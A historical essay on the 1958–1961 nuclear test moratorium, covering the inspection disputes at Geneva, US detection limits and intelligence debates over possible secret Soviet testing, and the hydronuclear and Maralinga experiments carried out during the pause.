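At the Conference of Experts, the Western scientists wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection. The Soviet delegation wanted the control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The Soviets repeated this demand at the political talks that opened on 31 October 1958, where they also wanted the host country to supply most of the staff at each control post. Under those rules, a state that had tested in secret could have blocked the inspection that would expose it. Eisenhower's *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (April 1959) called on-site inspection the "major stumbling block" and proposed that, if Moscow would not give up the veto, the powers begin by banning tests in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, which did not require automatic inspection.

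Khrushchev rejected a partial ban but yielded on the veto. On 15 May he suggested that the powers agree on a fixed number of inspections a year, so that the commission would not have to vote on each one. He gave no figure but said that "no large number would be necessary", since the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". Herter had reasoned similarly in March, when he told his colleagues that the president wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". John McCone, the head of the AEC, worried that this was a new concept, but other officials answered that no one had ever expected to catch every violation. In June, officials at a State Department meeting were told that 100 inspections a year would give a high probability of catching a violator. McCone thought even 100 was not quite enough.

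Technical uncertainty was only one reason for the gap. Burr and Montford report that Washington also valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. Khrushchev knew this, and later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Each visit would therefore have helped Washington and hurt Moscow in ways unrelated to the test ban. Better seismology could have reduced the number of visits the ban required, but not removed this conflict.

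On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a way of avoiding the hardest cases. A treaty would ban tests in the atmosphere and under water, tests at high altitude as far as the powers could monitor them, and underground tests above magnitude 4.75, while the three governments did joint research on how to monitor smaller ones. For explosions in Nevada rock, American scientists related magnitude (*m*) to yield in kilotons (*Y*) by

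*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*,

which makes 4.75 equal to about 19 kilotons. The proposal came with a quota of about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Burr and Montford describe this as 20 percent of the unidentified events, and Richards and Zavales as probably 30 percent. The disagreement itself shows how loose the count was, because twenty is a fifth of 100 events but three tenths of only 67.

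The formula was wrong in a way that none of the negotiators understood. Richards and Zavales report that magnitude 4.75 later proved to correspond to about ten kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at the main Soviet underground site, where the rock carries the signal better. The limit would therefore have held Soviet tests to about a quarter of the yield allowed for American ones. An early hint came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT underground and reported a signal as strong as that of a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. The claim was probably true, but Latter did not accept it because it came without supporting data.

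On 19 March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold and the joint research, on condition that the powers also stop testing below the threshold while the research went on. The treaty would then have included an uninspected moratorium on the tests that were hardest to detect. McCone and the Defense Department opposed this, but Eisenhower overruled them. After meeting Macmillan in late March, he accepted such a moratorium for one year, after which the next president would decide. The main questions left for the heads of government, who were to meet in Paris in May, were the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium.

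On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over its territory, and the Paris summit collapsed in the quarrel that followed, before the heads of government could discuss the number of inspections. The Geneva talks continued amid worse relations. In July the Soviet delegation gave its first figure, three inspections a year without a veto, and rejected the Western figure of twenty. The gap suggests that agreement in Paris would have been difficult even without the U-2 incident. Khrushchev might have offered more in May than his delegation did in July, since he had insisted on discussing the number only with other heads of government, but there is no evidence that he would have.

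The delegations also argued about control posts. The United States wanted 21 in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union offered 15. This dispute mattered much less than the one over inspections, because the Fisk panel estimated that having 15 posts instead of 21 would raise the count of unidentified Soviet events by less than 10 percent. In the spring of 1961 the Kennedy administration and the British lowered their demand to 19 posts and said they might accept as few as 12 inspections. They also offered to make the moratorium on small underground tests last three years. In July the State Department complained that Moscow had made no constructive response.

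### What the United States could see on its own

Without a treaty there were no control posts or inspection visits, so detecting a secret test depended on American stations outside Soviet territory. In March 1961 a panel assessed how well this could be done. Its chairman, James Fisk, had led the American scientists at the Conference of Experts, and its members included Bethe, generals and weapon designers. The panel estimated that the existing system had a 60 to 90 percent chance of detecting and identifying an explosion of five kilotons or more in the lower atmosphere over the Soviet Union or China. Above ten kilometres, the system might not be able to collect the debris needed for proof.

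The system had the same chance of detecting an underground explosion of at least five to ten kilotons in the Soviet Union, or ten to twenty in China, but it could not identify one. These figures apply to explosions that transferred energy to the surrounding rock as the Rainier test had. A tester who reduced that transfer by decoupling the explosion would have raised the limits by the same factor.

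The detection system also had gaps in remote regions and at high altitude. Because the Air Force had placed its stations around the Soviet Union, the panel thought they might miss an atmospheric explosion of several hundred kilotons in a remote part of the world. The system could detect almost nothing above 30 to 50 kilometres, although American intelligence had a good chance of noticing the rocket launch needed for a test at that height.

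The panel found that the proposed international network would detect tests in the Soviet atmosphere only about as well as the stations the United States already had. Its planners had chosen sites to suit the seismometers, and these were not always good places for the microphones. International control would have cost about $2 billion to install and $500 million a year to run, and most of its value over Soviet territory would have been in detecting underground tests. This helps to explain why the powers could agree, in the 1963 treaty, to ban tests everywhere except underground without any inspectors.

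The panel also expected that a Soviet official planning a secret test would not know exactly what American intelligence could detect, and would overestimate it. Herter had made a similar point in December 1959, when he said that uncertainty might deter a cheat better than a known limit would, since a cheat who knows the limit knows what he can get away with. American officials faced uncertainty too, because they could not rule out small or muffled underground tests. When the Panofsky panel reviewed the question in the summer of 1961, it could not say whether the Soviet Union was conducting them.

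## What did each side believe the others were doing?

On 25 April 1961, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, SNIE 11-9-61, "Possibility of Soviet Nuclear Testing During the Moratorium", but they evidently could not tell President John F. Kennedy whether the Soviet Union was testing in secret. The Panofsky panel also found that the intelligence permitted no conclusion. On 3 August, CIA director Allen Dulles wrote that the panel's finding agreed with the April estimate and that he had no important new information to add, according to an editors' note to Brown's *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (Brown)*.

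In the summer of 1961, the moratorium's third year, Kennedy's advisers accepted that they had no proof either way about Soviet cheating. They disagreed about what to assume in the meantime, how much a secret test would matter, and whether the United States should keep waiting.

### What the agencies had to go on

Besides the monitoring stations, the agencies had what Fisk's panel called other intelligence sources, which had helped alert the stations to the place and timing of Soviet test preparations over the twelve years to March 1961. These sources had produced no evidence that the Soviets had ever tried to hide a test's physical signals completely, although Soviet security was tight. But most of this experience came from years when the Soviet Union was testing openly, and the panel expected secret preparations to be harder to find. It rated the chance of noticing them as "poor-to-good".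 The agencies could identify areas where a secret test might take place, but the panel did not expect them to give advance warning of its time and exact location.

The agencies also reasoned from motive. *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), completed in January, predicted how other countries would react if the United States resumed testing. It listed what the Soviet Union could gain from its own tests: more yield for a given weight, savings in fissionable material, better small weapons, and data on explosions at very high altitude for use in missile defence. The agencies thought these incentives would probably exist "whether or not the USSR had conducted clandestine tests since 1958", and so left open whether it had. The intelligence chiefs of the Air Force and the Joint Staff rejected the whole paper, and the Joint Staff's chief called it "one-sided, misleading, and in large measure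 irrelevant". But they objected mainly to the weight it gave to foreign opinion, and neither claimed to know that the Soviets had cheated.

Soviet behaviour at Geneva influenced these judgments. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that in April John McCloy, Kennedy's adviser on disarmament, concluded that the Soviet negotiators intended to avoid a prompt agreement. A government that did not want a treaty might be preparing to test or already testing, or it might just prefer an uninspected moratorium to a treaty with inspectors.

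*Memorandum From Robert W. Komer of the National Security Council Staff* observed that intelligence could not show whether the Soviets were testing, while their technical reasons for testing increased with time. Their ability to test secretly presumably increased too, since they had longer to study and prepare. "Thus our worries will grow with time", Komer wrote. By this argument, American confidence in the moratorium would decline even if the Soviet Union was not testing, because nothing the intelligence agencies could observe would restore it. Komer saw little military gain for the United States if both countries resumed testing, but he feared ending up "in a real box" if only one of them did.

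### The Panofsky panel

Kennedy asked for another technical review, this time to help him decide whether to resume testing. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, chaired the panel. The other members were Norris Bradbury and John Foster, who directed the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories; George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser; the seismologist Frank Press; the statistician John Tukey; and Hans Bethe, James Fisk, William Baker, Louis Roddis and Walter Zinn. With both laboratory directors on it, the panel would be hard to dismiss as a group of test-ban supporters. On detection, though, it did not give a fully independent second opinion, because four of the eleven members, including Panofsky, had also served on Fisk's panel, and they endorsed the relevant parts of that panel's report "essentially without exception".

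Panofsky gave Kennedy the preliminary findings on 21 July, and the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent the report to the Defense Department a week later. The summary, in the Office of the Historian's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, begins, "We do not know whether or not the USSR has conducted any clandestine tests". The panel acknowledged some activity that might be connected with testing, but found it "equally compatible with other technical activities not involving nuclear tests". The Soviets could have tested underground without leaving evidence that American intelligence could find.

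The panel then compared the military consequences of three situations. If neither country tested, the United States would keep some technological superiority for a time. If both tested, they would probably reach about the same level of warhead technology fairly soon. If only the Soviet Union tested, secretly and underground, it could gain superiority "in as little as three to four years of extensive testing". The United States was therefore best off if both countries observed the pause and worst off if only it did, but it could not tell whether the Soviet Union was observing it.

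The word "extensive" is an important qualification, because the panel thought that a limited number of secret underground tests in the kiloton range would very likely escape detection. Larger secret explosions, even in the megaton class, were also possible, but they would cost more, take longer, teach the testers less and carry a growing risk of exposure. The more secret testing the Soviets did, the more likely ordinary intelligence was to discover it. The extensive programme that could overturn the American lead in three or four years would therefore be the hardest to hide.

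The panel advised Kennedy that he could wait. It judged that none of the weapons tests under discussion was so urgent that "a reasonable delay" would be critical. One of them concerned the neutron bomb, a proposed weapon that would kill mainly by radiation. The first usable device was expected in 1965 at the earliest, and delaying tests by a year or two would not appreciably change that date. In the long run a halt would slow American military progress, although work in other fields could make up much of the loss. For the near future, then, Kennedy could decide mainly on political grounds.

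### The same evidence, read differently

Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, started from the same uncertainty and reached a more urgent conclusion. On 28 July McNamara, in *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President's Adviser on Disarmament*, recommended that the United States prepare to resume testing. The "crucial fact", he wrote, was that the United States did not know whether the Soviet Union was testing, and he set against it four things that it did know:

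- The Soviet Union had a motive to test.
- There had been unexplained activity at Soviet sites suitable for underground testing, and the weapons laboratories were still in contact with organisations that had worked on tests before the moratorium.
- The Soviets could have tested underground with "next to no risk of detection".
- They had consistently rejected arrangements that would give reasonable assurance that they were not testing.

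He judged from this that the Soviet Union might be testing or planning to test in secret, that the chances of grave consequences were "substantial", and that resuming tests was less risky than continuing an "unpoliced moratorium".

These four points show that cheating was possible, but they do little to show that it was happening. An honest Soviet government would have had the same motive and opportunity. The Soviets also had reasons unrelated to testing for keeping inspectors out. The Panofsky panel had found the remaining evidence, activity at the sites, equally consistent with innocent work. McNamara's own letter shows how easily such activity could mislead. The United States had spent about $2 million on tunnels in hard rock for a nuclear shot called Hard Hat, and had finished a tunnel and shaft for another, although Kennedy had not decided to test. A Soviet analyst with good information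 about Nevada could have drawn up a similar list of unexplained activities.

Probability theory helps to explain why nearly three years of watching had not brought the officials closer together. Let *T* stand for secret Soviet tests and *E* for whatever the United States observed. By Bayes' rule, the odds on cheating after an observation are

odds after = odds before × *P*(*E* given *T*) / *P*(*E* given no *T*).

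If the activity at the sites was equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. They changed only slightly when the detection system picked up nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States had a one in ten chance of detecting a small underground test. An official who had put the chance of one such test at 30 percent would lower it to 28 percent after hearing nothing, and a more suspicious colleague would go from 60 to 57. Both would be reasoning correctly, and they would still disagree by about as much as before.

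Brown, the physicist who had advised the delegation at Geneva, now ran research at the Defense Department and answered Wiesner on McNamara's behalf. He agreed that there was not enough evidence to decide whether the Soviets had been testing. "For this reason", he continued, "it seems prudent to assume that they may have been doing so." He wanted the panel to state that its three to four years ran from the start of any Soviet tests, which might have been as early as November 1958.

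The amendment mattered because the estimate depended heavily on when secret testing began. If it began in August 1961, the Soviet Union could not gain superiority before the summer of 1964, but if it had begun in November 1958, superiority might come as early as November 1961. Brown was right that the panel should have stated its starting date. He was less convincing if he meant that the worst case was likely, because it required nearly three years of extensive testing that had left only ambiguous signs. Even so, he conceded that a few more months of delay would probably have little military effect. The Defense Department held that underground testing should resume "as soon as it is politically expedient".

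The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had been unhappy with the scientific reviews since March. General Herbert Loper had refused to endorse the final section of the Fisk report, on the military effects of a ban. According to a note to the *Memorandum From the President's Adviser on Disarmament (McCloy) to President Kennedy*, the Chiefs supported him. They thought the section gave too little emphasis to the consequences of a major breakthrough by either side, the need for safety and reliability tests, and the military's need for data on weapons effects. In August they also objected to the Panofsky report, claiming that it contained many inaccuracies and military judgments they disagreed with.

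McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, called the Chiefs' paper "very bad" in *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy, August 8*, and wondered whether the Chiefs could substantiate their claim. He thought the argument over whether the Soviets had cheated overlooked the fact that clandestine testing "is not an absolute matter", because different amounts of testing carried different risks. He wanted to know whether American intelligence would in future be able to identify "a really large-scale" secret programme, and suggested that Kennedy ask Dulles.

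The earlier illustration supports Bundy's point. If each test still has a one in ten chance of being noticed, and the chances are independent, the probability that a programme of twenty tests escapes notice entirely is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 percent. After hearing nothing, the official who thought such a programme 30 percent likely should lower that estimate to about 5 percent, and the one who began at 60 percent should come down to about 15. A detection system that reveals almost nothing about a single test can therefore be quite informative about a campaign. In practice the chances would not be independent, because testers who had found a good way to hide one explosion would use it again, which makes silence less reassuring. But a campaign also needs more people, digging and supplies, which gives intelligence agencies more to find.

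### The meeting of 8 August 1961

When Kennedy discussed the report with the National Security Council, Panofsky stressed that a party intent on concealment could always succeed with enough effort, according to *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*, from the Office of the Historian. Kennedy asked him to respond to the Joint Chiefs' criticisms, but Panofsky said he could not because the Chiefs had not specified them.

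General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then explained the chiefs' worries more clearly. They lacked intelligence about current Soviet activity, Soviet weapons and the size of the stockpile, and what the Soviet Union might have done since 1958. They did not object to a "reasonable delay", but their position depended on how it was defined. Dulles strongly defended his agency, saying that it knew much more about the Soviet stockpile than Lemnitzer supposed. This was consistent with his memorandum of five days earlier, since an agency can know a good deal about a country's existing weapons without knowing whether it has recently tested another.

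McCloy, who had recently talked with Khrushchev, added that Khrushchev had remarked in a discussion of chemical explosions that "it all depends on what you mean by testing". A suspicious listener could take this as a hint that the Soviets were doing something they preferred not to call a test. Glenn Seaborg, the new head of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the Soviets might well be conducting laboratory experiments with a much higher yield limit than the American one. But Khrushchev may only have meant that the governments had never agreed on a definition. McNamara had made much the same point in July, when he warned that the line between "laboratory experiments" and "testing" was not clear.

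The advisers also disagreed about who would gain if both sides tested. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, argued that testing brought progress and that progress mattered more to the United States than to the Soviet Union. The panel had expected the two countries to end up about equal. Bundy had warned Kennedy that morning that soldiers tend to think about what their own side could do with new weapons while "minimizing what the enemy can do with the same opportunity".

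McCloy wanted to wait until 1962 because the UN General Assembly was about to meet. According to Bundy's minutes, Kennedy thought the United States clearly should resume testing fairly soon, though the United Nations was a serious problem. Publicly, he thought, the government would have to emphasize the panel's finding "if we cannot prove that the Soviet Union is not testing".

According to the minutes, Kennedy asked for proof that the Soviet Union was not cheating, which no panel or monitoring system could have supplied. He proposed to tell the public that his scientists did not know, and to treat that uncertainty as a reason to resume testing, without accusing the Soviet Union of cheating. This was more honest than an accusation without evidence, but the Soviet Union could have met his standard only by admitting inspectors. The wording of the minutes calls for some caution because Bundy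 drafted them on 5 September, four weeks after the meeting and after the Soviet Union had resumed testing.

Kennedy also asked Taylor to sort out the disagreement over intelligence with Lemnitzer, Dulles and Panofsky. On 15 August Bundy repeated the request and asked for a statement of each position within two weeks if the differences proved basic. That deadline fell three days before the first Soviet test.

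### What London and Moscow suspected

Harold Macmillan's government knew the limits of detection as well as Washington did. By the usual account, it thought that a few undetected Soviet tests would do little to change the military balance, and it worried more about losing a treaty. That fits its decision in the spring of 1961 to join Washington in offering the Soviets a three-year moratorium on small underground tests. Neither government would have been likely to make that offer if it had been convinced that the Soviets were already cheating underground. Domestic politics also gave Macmillan reason to be patient. The American agencies had predicted in January that a US resumption would be especially hard to justify in Britain, where the popular press and much of the Labour Party would seize on it.

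In October 1958 the Soviet government claimed that no nuclear explosion went undetected. This made it awkward to accuse the West of secret tests, because suggesting that the Americans were testing unnoticed in Nevada would have conceded the American argument for inspection.

The Soviet Union's recorded complaints concerned activities that were not secret. In 1959 and again in March 1961, the Soviets told the United States that continued French testing was giving NATO a one-sided advantage, according to the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing*. France tested openly in the Sahara, but Moscow could not tell how much the French shared with their allies, because no instrument could detect an exchange of test results the way a seismometer might detect a secret explosion.

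By the usual account, Soviet negotiators were also suspicious of the nuclear explosions that the United States wanted to carry out for research on detection, under a programme called Vela. American intelligence had warned in January that Soviet-bloc spokesmen would call any American explosion military, whatever its stated purpose. That charge would have had some basis. McNamara proposed in his letter that Hard Hat, a weapons-effects test meant to show how well underground structures survived a blast, should also supply seismic data and replace one of the Vela explosions.

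The Soviet leaders may have expected, above all, that the Americans would soon resume testing openly. The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing*, an estimate of 7 September 1961, attributed this belief to them, and Kistiakowsky had already told Bundy that the Russians were "champing at the bit", hoping an American test would free them to act. Both are American guesses about Soviet thinking, but they fit the Soviet pledge of August 1959 not to resume testing unless the Western powers did so first.

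### What later evidence shows

Researchers have since compiled lists of nuclear explosions, including one by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for 1945 to 1998. *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, from the American environmental organisation NRDC, covers all known Soviet tests. By the usual account, the published lists show no test by the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain between 3 November 1958 and 1 September 1961. The only tests in that interval were French. The same accounts date the first Soviet underground test to October 1961. If that is correct, the secret underground programme Washington feared did not exist.

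American officials seem to have come to the same view. The Carter administration paper from the late 1970s that mentions the Soviet complaints about France says simply that the Soviets "ceased testing in November" 1958 and that the moratorium lasted until 1961. The officials who wrote it were summarizing the history for their own government and had no obvious reason to protect the Soviet reputation. But they were not investigating whether the Soviets had cheated, so the absence of any mention of secret tests is only modest evidence that there were none.

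The Soviet tests of autumn 1961 offered another check on whether the Soviets had tested in secret. In their September estimate, the agencies had reasoned that if they had, some of the new shots would be designed to exploit the results. By November, American scientists had analysed many of the shots. Herbert Scoville, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, told senior officials that the first tests showed "only moderate improvements" and that the series later became more significant, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. He said that the Soviets had obviously pursued design work vigorously since 1958, and the minutes record no suggestion that they had tested in secret. Three years of extensive secret testing would probably have produced more than moderate improvements in the first shots, but one or two small experiments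 might not have.

The lists cannot exclude those experiments. For Soviet tests they depend heavily on what the Soviet and later the Russian authorities chose to disclose, and independent evidence is weakest for small underground explosions, the kind at issue here. NRDC explains that the United States and Russia count two or more underground explosions as a single test if they occur within a tenth of a second of each other and inside a circle two kilometres across. This rule can lower the count, but it would not remove an isolated explosion at a test site from the record. Laboratory experiments that released almost no nuclear energy are a more serious gap, because a government could carry them out without counting them as tests, as the United States did during the pause.

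Some of the "unexplained activities" that American intelligence noticed in July 1961 may have been Soviet preparations for open tests. McNamara's letter considered three situations: both countries testing after an American resumption, neither testing, and the Soviets testing in secret. He did not include an open Soviet resumption while the United States was still not testing, and Bundy's minutes of 8 August do not show anyone raising it. Yet Scoville later estimated that the Soviet Union had probably been preparing the logistics of its autumn series since the spring, with a heavy build-up in the north from about July. McNamara was writing about sites suited to underground testing, however, so the activities and the build-up may have been unrelated.

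## What weapons work continued during the pause?

None of the declarations of 1958–1960 defined a nuclear test, so each government decided for itself which experiments it had given up. The United States and Britain kept detonating conventional explosives together with plutonium or uranium, and kept the details secret. The Soviet Union did similar work at some point, but the published totals do not show whether it did so during these years. The American ability to conduct a full nuclear test declined, partly because officials feared that visible preparations would look like bad faith.

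### What the promises left open

William Ogle, a senior tester at Los Alamos, recalled in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985) that American testers at first expected the pause to allow explosions for civil engineering, safety shots and conceivably even shots with "just a little" yield. Ogle died before he could finish the book, and four colleagues completed it. One of them, Donald Westervelt, also co-wrote the main account of the American experiments during the pause, so the two histories are not independent.

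*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) states that when the moratorium began, nobody discussed experiments too small for an outsider to observe, and the US government had no policy on them and no official definition of a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt suggest calling an explosion nuclear if the material releases at least as much fission energy per gram as ordinary high explosive releases. This is a sensible physical boundary, but they proposed it almost thirty years later, and neither side had agreed to it in 1958.

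Explosions for civilian purposes raised the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Under a programme called Plowshare, Livermore wanted to blast a harbour in Alaska and set off a ten-kiloton device in New Mexico salt. In January 1959 the American delegation at Geneva proposed that a treaty permit such explosions. The parties would put the devices in a guarded store by the day they signed, and nobody would look inside them. The Soviet delegation rejected the idea, then accepted some peaceful explosions provided that it could examine the devices and both sides had the same number. This caution was reasonable. Ogle writes that people in the AEC knew it would be very simple to test weapons under the Plowshare label unless someone monitored the shots in great detail, but that it was "simply not proper" to admit this. The United States carried out no Plowshare explosion before September 1961.

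The halt also did not cover weapons production. Factories kept building weapons from designs that the laboratories had tested before November 1958, and a fault in some of those designs led to the experiments at Los Alamos.

### The safety experiments at Los Alamos

The safety tests of the 1950s checked whether a weapon was one-point safe, meaning that an accidental detonation of its explosive at a single point would produce no significant nuclear yield. Mechanical safeguards had achieved this in early weapons, but they were hard to fit into the lighter designs of the later 1950s, which had to be safe even when fully assembled. Computers of the time could not reliably predict whether a design would pass, so the laboratories relied on tests. Los Alamos devoted 29 shots to the new designs between 1955 and 1957, and more than a third of them were safety tests.

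The pause gave designers time to study the puzzling results of the last safety tests. In June 1959 two designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that several weapons in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might not be one-point safe after all. A weapon that had passed a test could still be unsafe if an accident set off its explosive at a different point. The finding cast doubt on the safety of four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958. The military halted production in some cases and severely restricted how crews could handle the weapons. Los Alamos could not confirm a new design without nuclear tests. Adding mechanical safeguards was undesirable for all the weapons and impractical for some important ones.

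On 26 August 1959, the day Eisenhower extended the suspension to the end of the year, Los Alamos proposed continuing weapons work through hydronuclear experiments. These use far less uranium or plutonium than a nuclear explosion requires, and they release almost no nuclear energy. The laboratory would proceed in small steps and stop below an agreed limit. Its director, Norris Bradbury, insisted that his staff be confident that the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy", and that the president understood its full implications whether or not he announced it.

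Eisenhower agreed in September. He made no announcement, but officials were to have one ready. On 18 December John McCone, the head of the AEC, wrote to him that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than one pound of high explosive. A message to Bradbury dated 31 December confirmed the president's approval and classed the experiments as "not a nuclear weapon test" under the terms of the moratorium.

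If the experiments counted as tests, holding them unannounced would have broken the promise Eisenhower had made two days earlier to announce any resumption in advance. It would also have freed the Soviet Union from its pledge. Eisenhower's public statement had reserved the right to "laboratory-type experimentation", a phrase broad enough to cover the experiments without disclosing them.

The first experiment took place on 12 January 1960, 50 to 100 feet underground at a remote site at Los Alamos. Eight more followed by 11 February. By 1 April the team had answered the most urgent safety questions, and no experiment had released more than the equivalent of about a thousandth of a pound of TNT. Los Alamos carried out 35 in all, and Livermore carried out a smaller number in Nevada. Most of those that Thorn and Westervelt describe concerned safety or the data needed to predict it. The largest,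 in June 1961, released the equivalent of four-tenths of a pound of TNT. They describe it only as a "criticality experiment" on a modified weapon design, without giving a safety purpose.

The results confirmed that the danger was real. For the first weapon, the laboratory could refit the stockpile with a safer version that, by luck, it had fully tested before the pause. For another weapon, close to production, the experiments showed what a safe version would look like but not how powerful it would be. That weapon had to wait until well after full testing resumed, and the laboratory then needed a long series of tests to make it both safe and adequate.

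Thorn and Westervelt point to the 1966 accident at Palomares, Spain, when a B-52 bomber crashed and the explosive in one of its weapons detonated, scattering plutonium but producing no nuclear yield. They calculate that without the refit, a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely. They do not say how likely it was with the refit, so we can't tell from this comparison how close Palomares came to a nuclear explosion. But the comparison does show why a government that had found the fault would have been reluctant to wait for a treaty before fixing it.

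They also conclude that a state that relies on nuclear weapons can get into "serious trouble" when it stops testing. Both men came from a weapons laboratory, and their own account partly supports the opposite conclusion. The designers found the fault while testing was suspended, when they had time to analyse old data, and the last test series had left them believing that some of the weapons were safe.

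### From one pound to one ton

By the usual account, Kennedy authorised laboratory tests of up to one ton of TNT equivalent in August 1961, a few weeks before the pause ended. Thorn and Westervelt do not mention this decision, and nothing they describe came near the new limit. The new limit was roughly 2,000 times the one-pound limit of December 1959, which was far below the yield of any ordinary weapons test. It left hardly any margin between laboratory tests and full-scale ones, because the United States had counted the 1958 Hamilton shot, which yielded 1.2 tons, as a full-scale test.

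Khrushchev's remark to John McCloy that summer, that "it all depends on what you mean by testing", therefore described American practice rather well, though there is no sign that he knew this. The Los Alamos experiments were far too small for any seismic station to detect, and according to Thorn and Westervelt they remained virtually unknown outside the laboratory until George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, mentioned them in a 1976 memoir. Moscow had been told only that laboratory work would continue.

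American officials knew that their own government had used the gap in the moratorium to run laboratory experiments, and this may have fed their suspicions of the Soviet Union. In August 1961 Glenn Seaborg, McCone's successor, suggested that the Soviets might be running such experiments too, with a much higher yield limit.

### British trials and Soviet experiments

Britain exploded no nuclear weapons during the pause, but it continued a long programme of smaller trials at Maralinga, in the South Australian desert. *British Atomic Tests in Australia*, an entry in an encyclopedia of Australian science (EOAS), lists five series that ran for some part of the pause. Kittens, Tims and Rats tested weapon components. Vixen A, from 1959 to 1961, examined how radioactive material disperses. In Vixen B, which began in 1960, crews detonated conventional explosives with plutonium to study the possible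 effects of an accident.

British officials renamed this work twice. They called the experiments "minor trials" until October 1958, the month before the pause, when they began calling them "Assessment Tests". In December 1959 they renamed the whole programme the "Maralinga Experimental Programme", dropping the word "test". The timing suggests, but does not prove, that officials had the Geneva talks in mind.

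Vixen B did far more physical harm than the Los Alamos experiments. Ruff (2022) reports in *British testing in Australia* that the Vixen trials scattered 22 kilograms of plutonium, some of it over hundreds of kilometres, and attributes most of the lasting contamination to the minor trials. Part of this contamination came from another round of Vixen B in 1963, after the moratorium had ended. A talk summary in the programme of iCHSTM (2013), an international congress of historians of science, describes Vixen B as "arguably in defiance" of the moratorium. "Arguably" is fair, because the British declaration of August 1959 concerned the resumption of nuclear tests, and an experiment that spreads plutonium with conventional explosive need not be one. But if fallout was the reason to stop testing, as the Soviets argued in their appeal of March 1958, Vixen B violated the purpose of the pause more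 clearly than an underground experiment that released a thousandth of a pound of nuclear energy.

The Australian government hosted the trials but had little effective say in them, and its public knew almost nothing about them. In 1985 a Royal Commission described "persistent deception and paranoid secrecy" on the British side. The Conversation's *Dig for secrets* accepts that a case might be made for total secrecy at the time, though a debatable one for Vixen B, but sees no reason for hiding the contamination afterwards. The recorded Soviet complaints of these years concerned French tests and American research explosions. Moscow either did not know about Vixen B or did not want to start an argument about what counted as a test.

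Soviet work during the pause is the hardest to judge. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a private website, reports about 100 Soviet hydronuclear experiments, each below 100 kilograms of TNT equivalent, but gives no dates. The Pulitzer Center's *Plutonium Mountain* also describes undated experiments at the Semipalatinsk range in Kazakhstan, where Soviet scientists used conventional explosives on plutonium and uranium, in some cases to check weapon safety. It is unclear whether any of this work took place between 1958 and 1961.

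Russian authorities do not count hydronuclear experiments as nuclear tests, and neither did the American government in 1959. Russia's published summary of all Soviet nuclear tests omits them, and a 1998 volume from the Sarov weapons laboratory, listed in Johnston's Archive's *Database of nuclear tests, USSR/Russia*, lists "Nuclear Tests" and "Hydronuclear Experiments" separately in its title. The lack of Soviet entries for the years of the pause is therefore not evidence for or against such experiments.

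### How ready was the United States to test again?

In August 1958, Eisenhower told the AEC and the Defense Department to keep their capacity to test. Ogle's history shows that they quickly lost much of it, mainly because a testing organisation needs money and work.

Livermore, under Edward Teller, pressed for tunnels in Nevada and for any kind of explosion the rules might allow. At Los Alamos, Bradbury thought a moratorium, or even a permanent ban, might benefit the United States, and he saw no need for a rapid response. He said a new weapon took four years to get from test to stockpile, and asked, "What do a few months matter?" In the meantime, his testers analysed samples from earlier shots, including foreign ones, improved their theories of fireballs, and ran experimental reactors for nuclear rockets. But by the time the safety problem arose in mid-1959, much of the laboratory's testing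 expertise had dispersed. Thorn and Westervelt credit the hydronuclear programme with restoring some of it.

The armed services made deeper cuts. The Air Force's Special Weapons Center fell from about 1,000 people in 1958 to 14 in 1961, by Ogle's figures. The squadron that flew through radioactive clouds to collect samples kept operating at first, because it could sample clouds from the rocket reactors and the Air Force found it other tasks. In late 1959, Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates ordered all preparations for nuclear testing to stop by 1 January 1960.

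By then officials had also concluded that the United States would probably never test in the atmosphere again, because the public feared fallout and a ban on atmospheric tests looked likely. They expected any future tests to be underground or in space. They therefore cut back operations at Eniwetok, the Pacific proving ground, where the Army's contingent shrank from 1,000 at the end of 1958 to about 20 a year later. On 31 August 1959 they also dissolved Task Group 7.1, which had planned the scientific side of the Pacific tests for ten years. Ogle, who had worked closely with the group and regretted its loss, calls this possibly the most serious single step in winding down the country's ability to test in the atmosphere. But he concedes that the testers might not have resumed any sooner or learned any more if the United States had maintained Eniwetok.

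The Nevada test site was supposed to be ready to resume testing within 90 days. In June 1959 planners thought they could meet this target for underground shots by November if Washington approved the construction, but General Alfred Starbird, who directed the AEC's weapons programme, withheld authorisation for Livermore's new sites pending a review. By September Los Alamos still had no approval for the deep holes it wanted, and it sent most of its equipment home. In January 1960 Starbird released $3.3 million for Livermore's construction, and a month later $700,000 for Los Alamos, with instructions to avoid publicity. That spring the site's engineers turned to seismic research, and from June until early 1961 there was no money for weapons-test readiness in Nevada.

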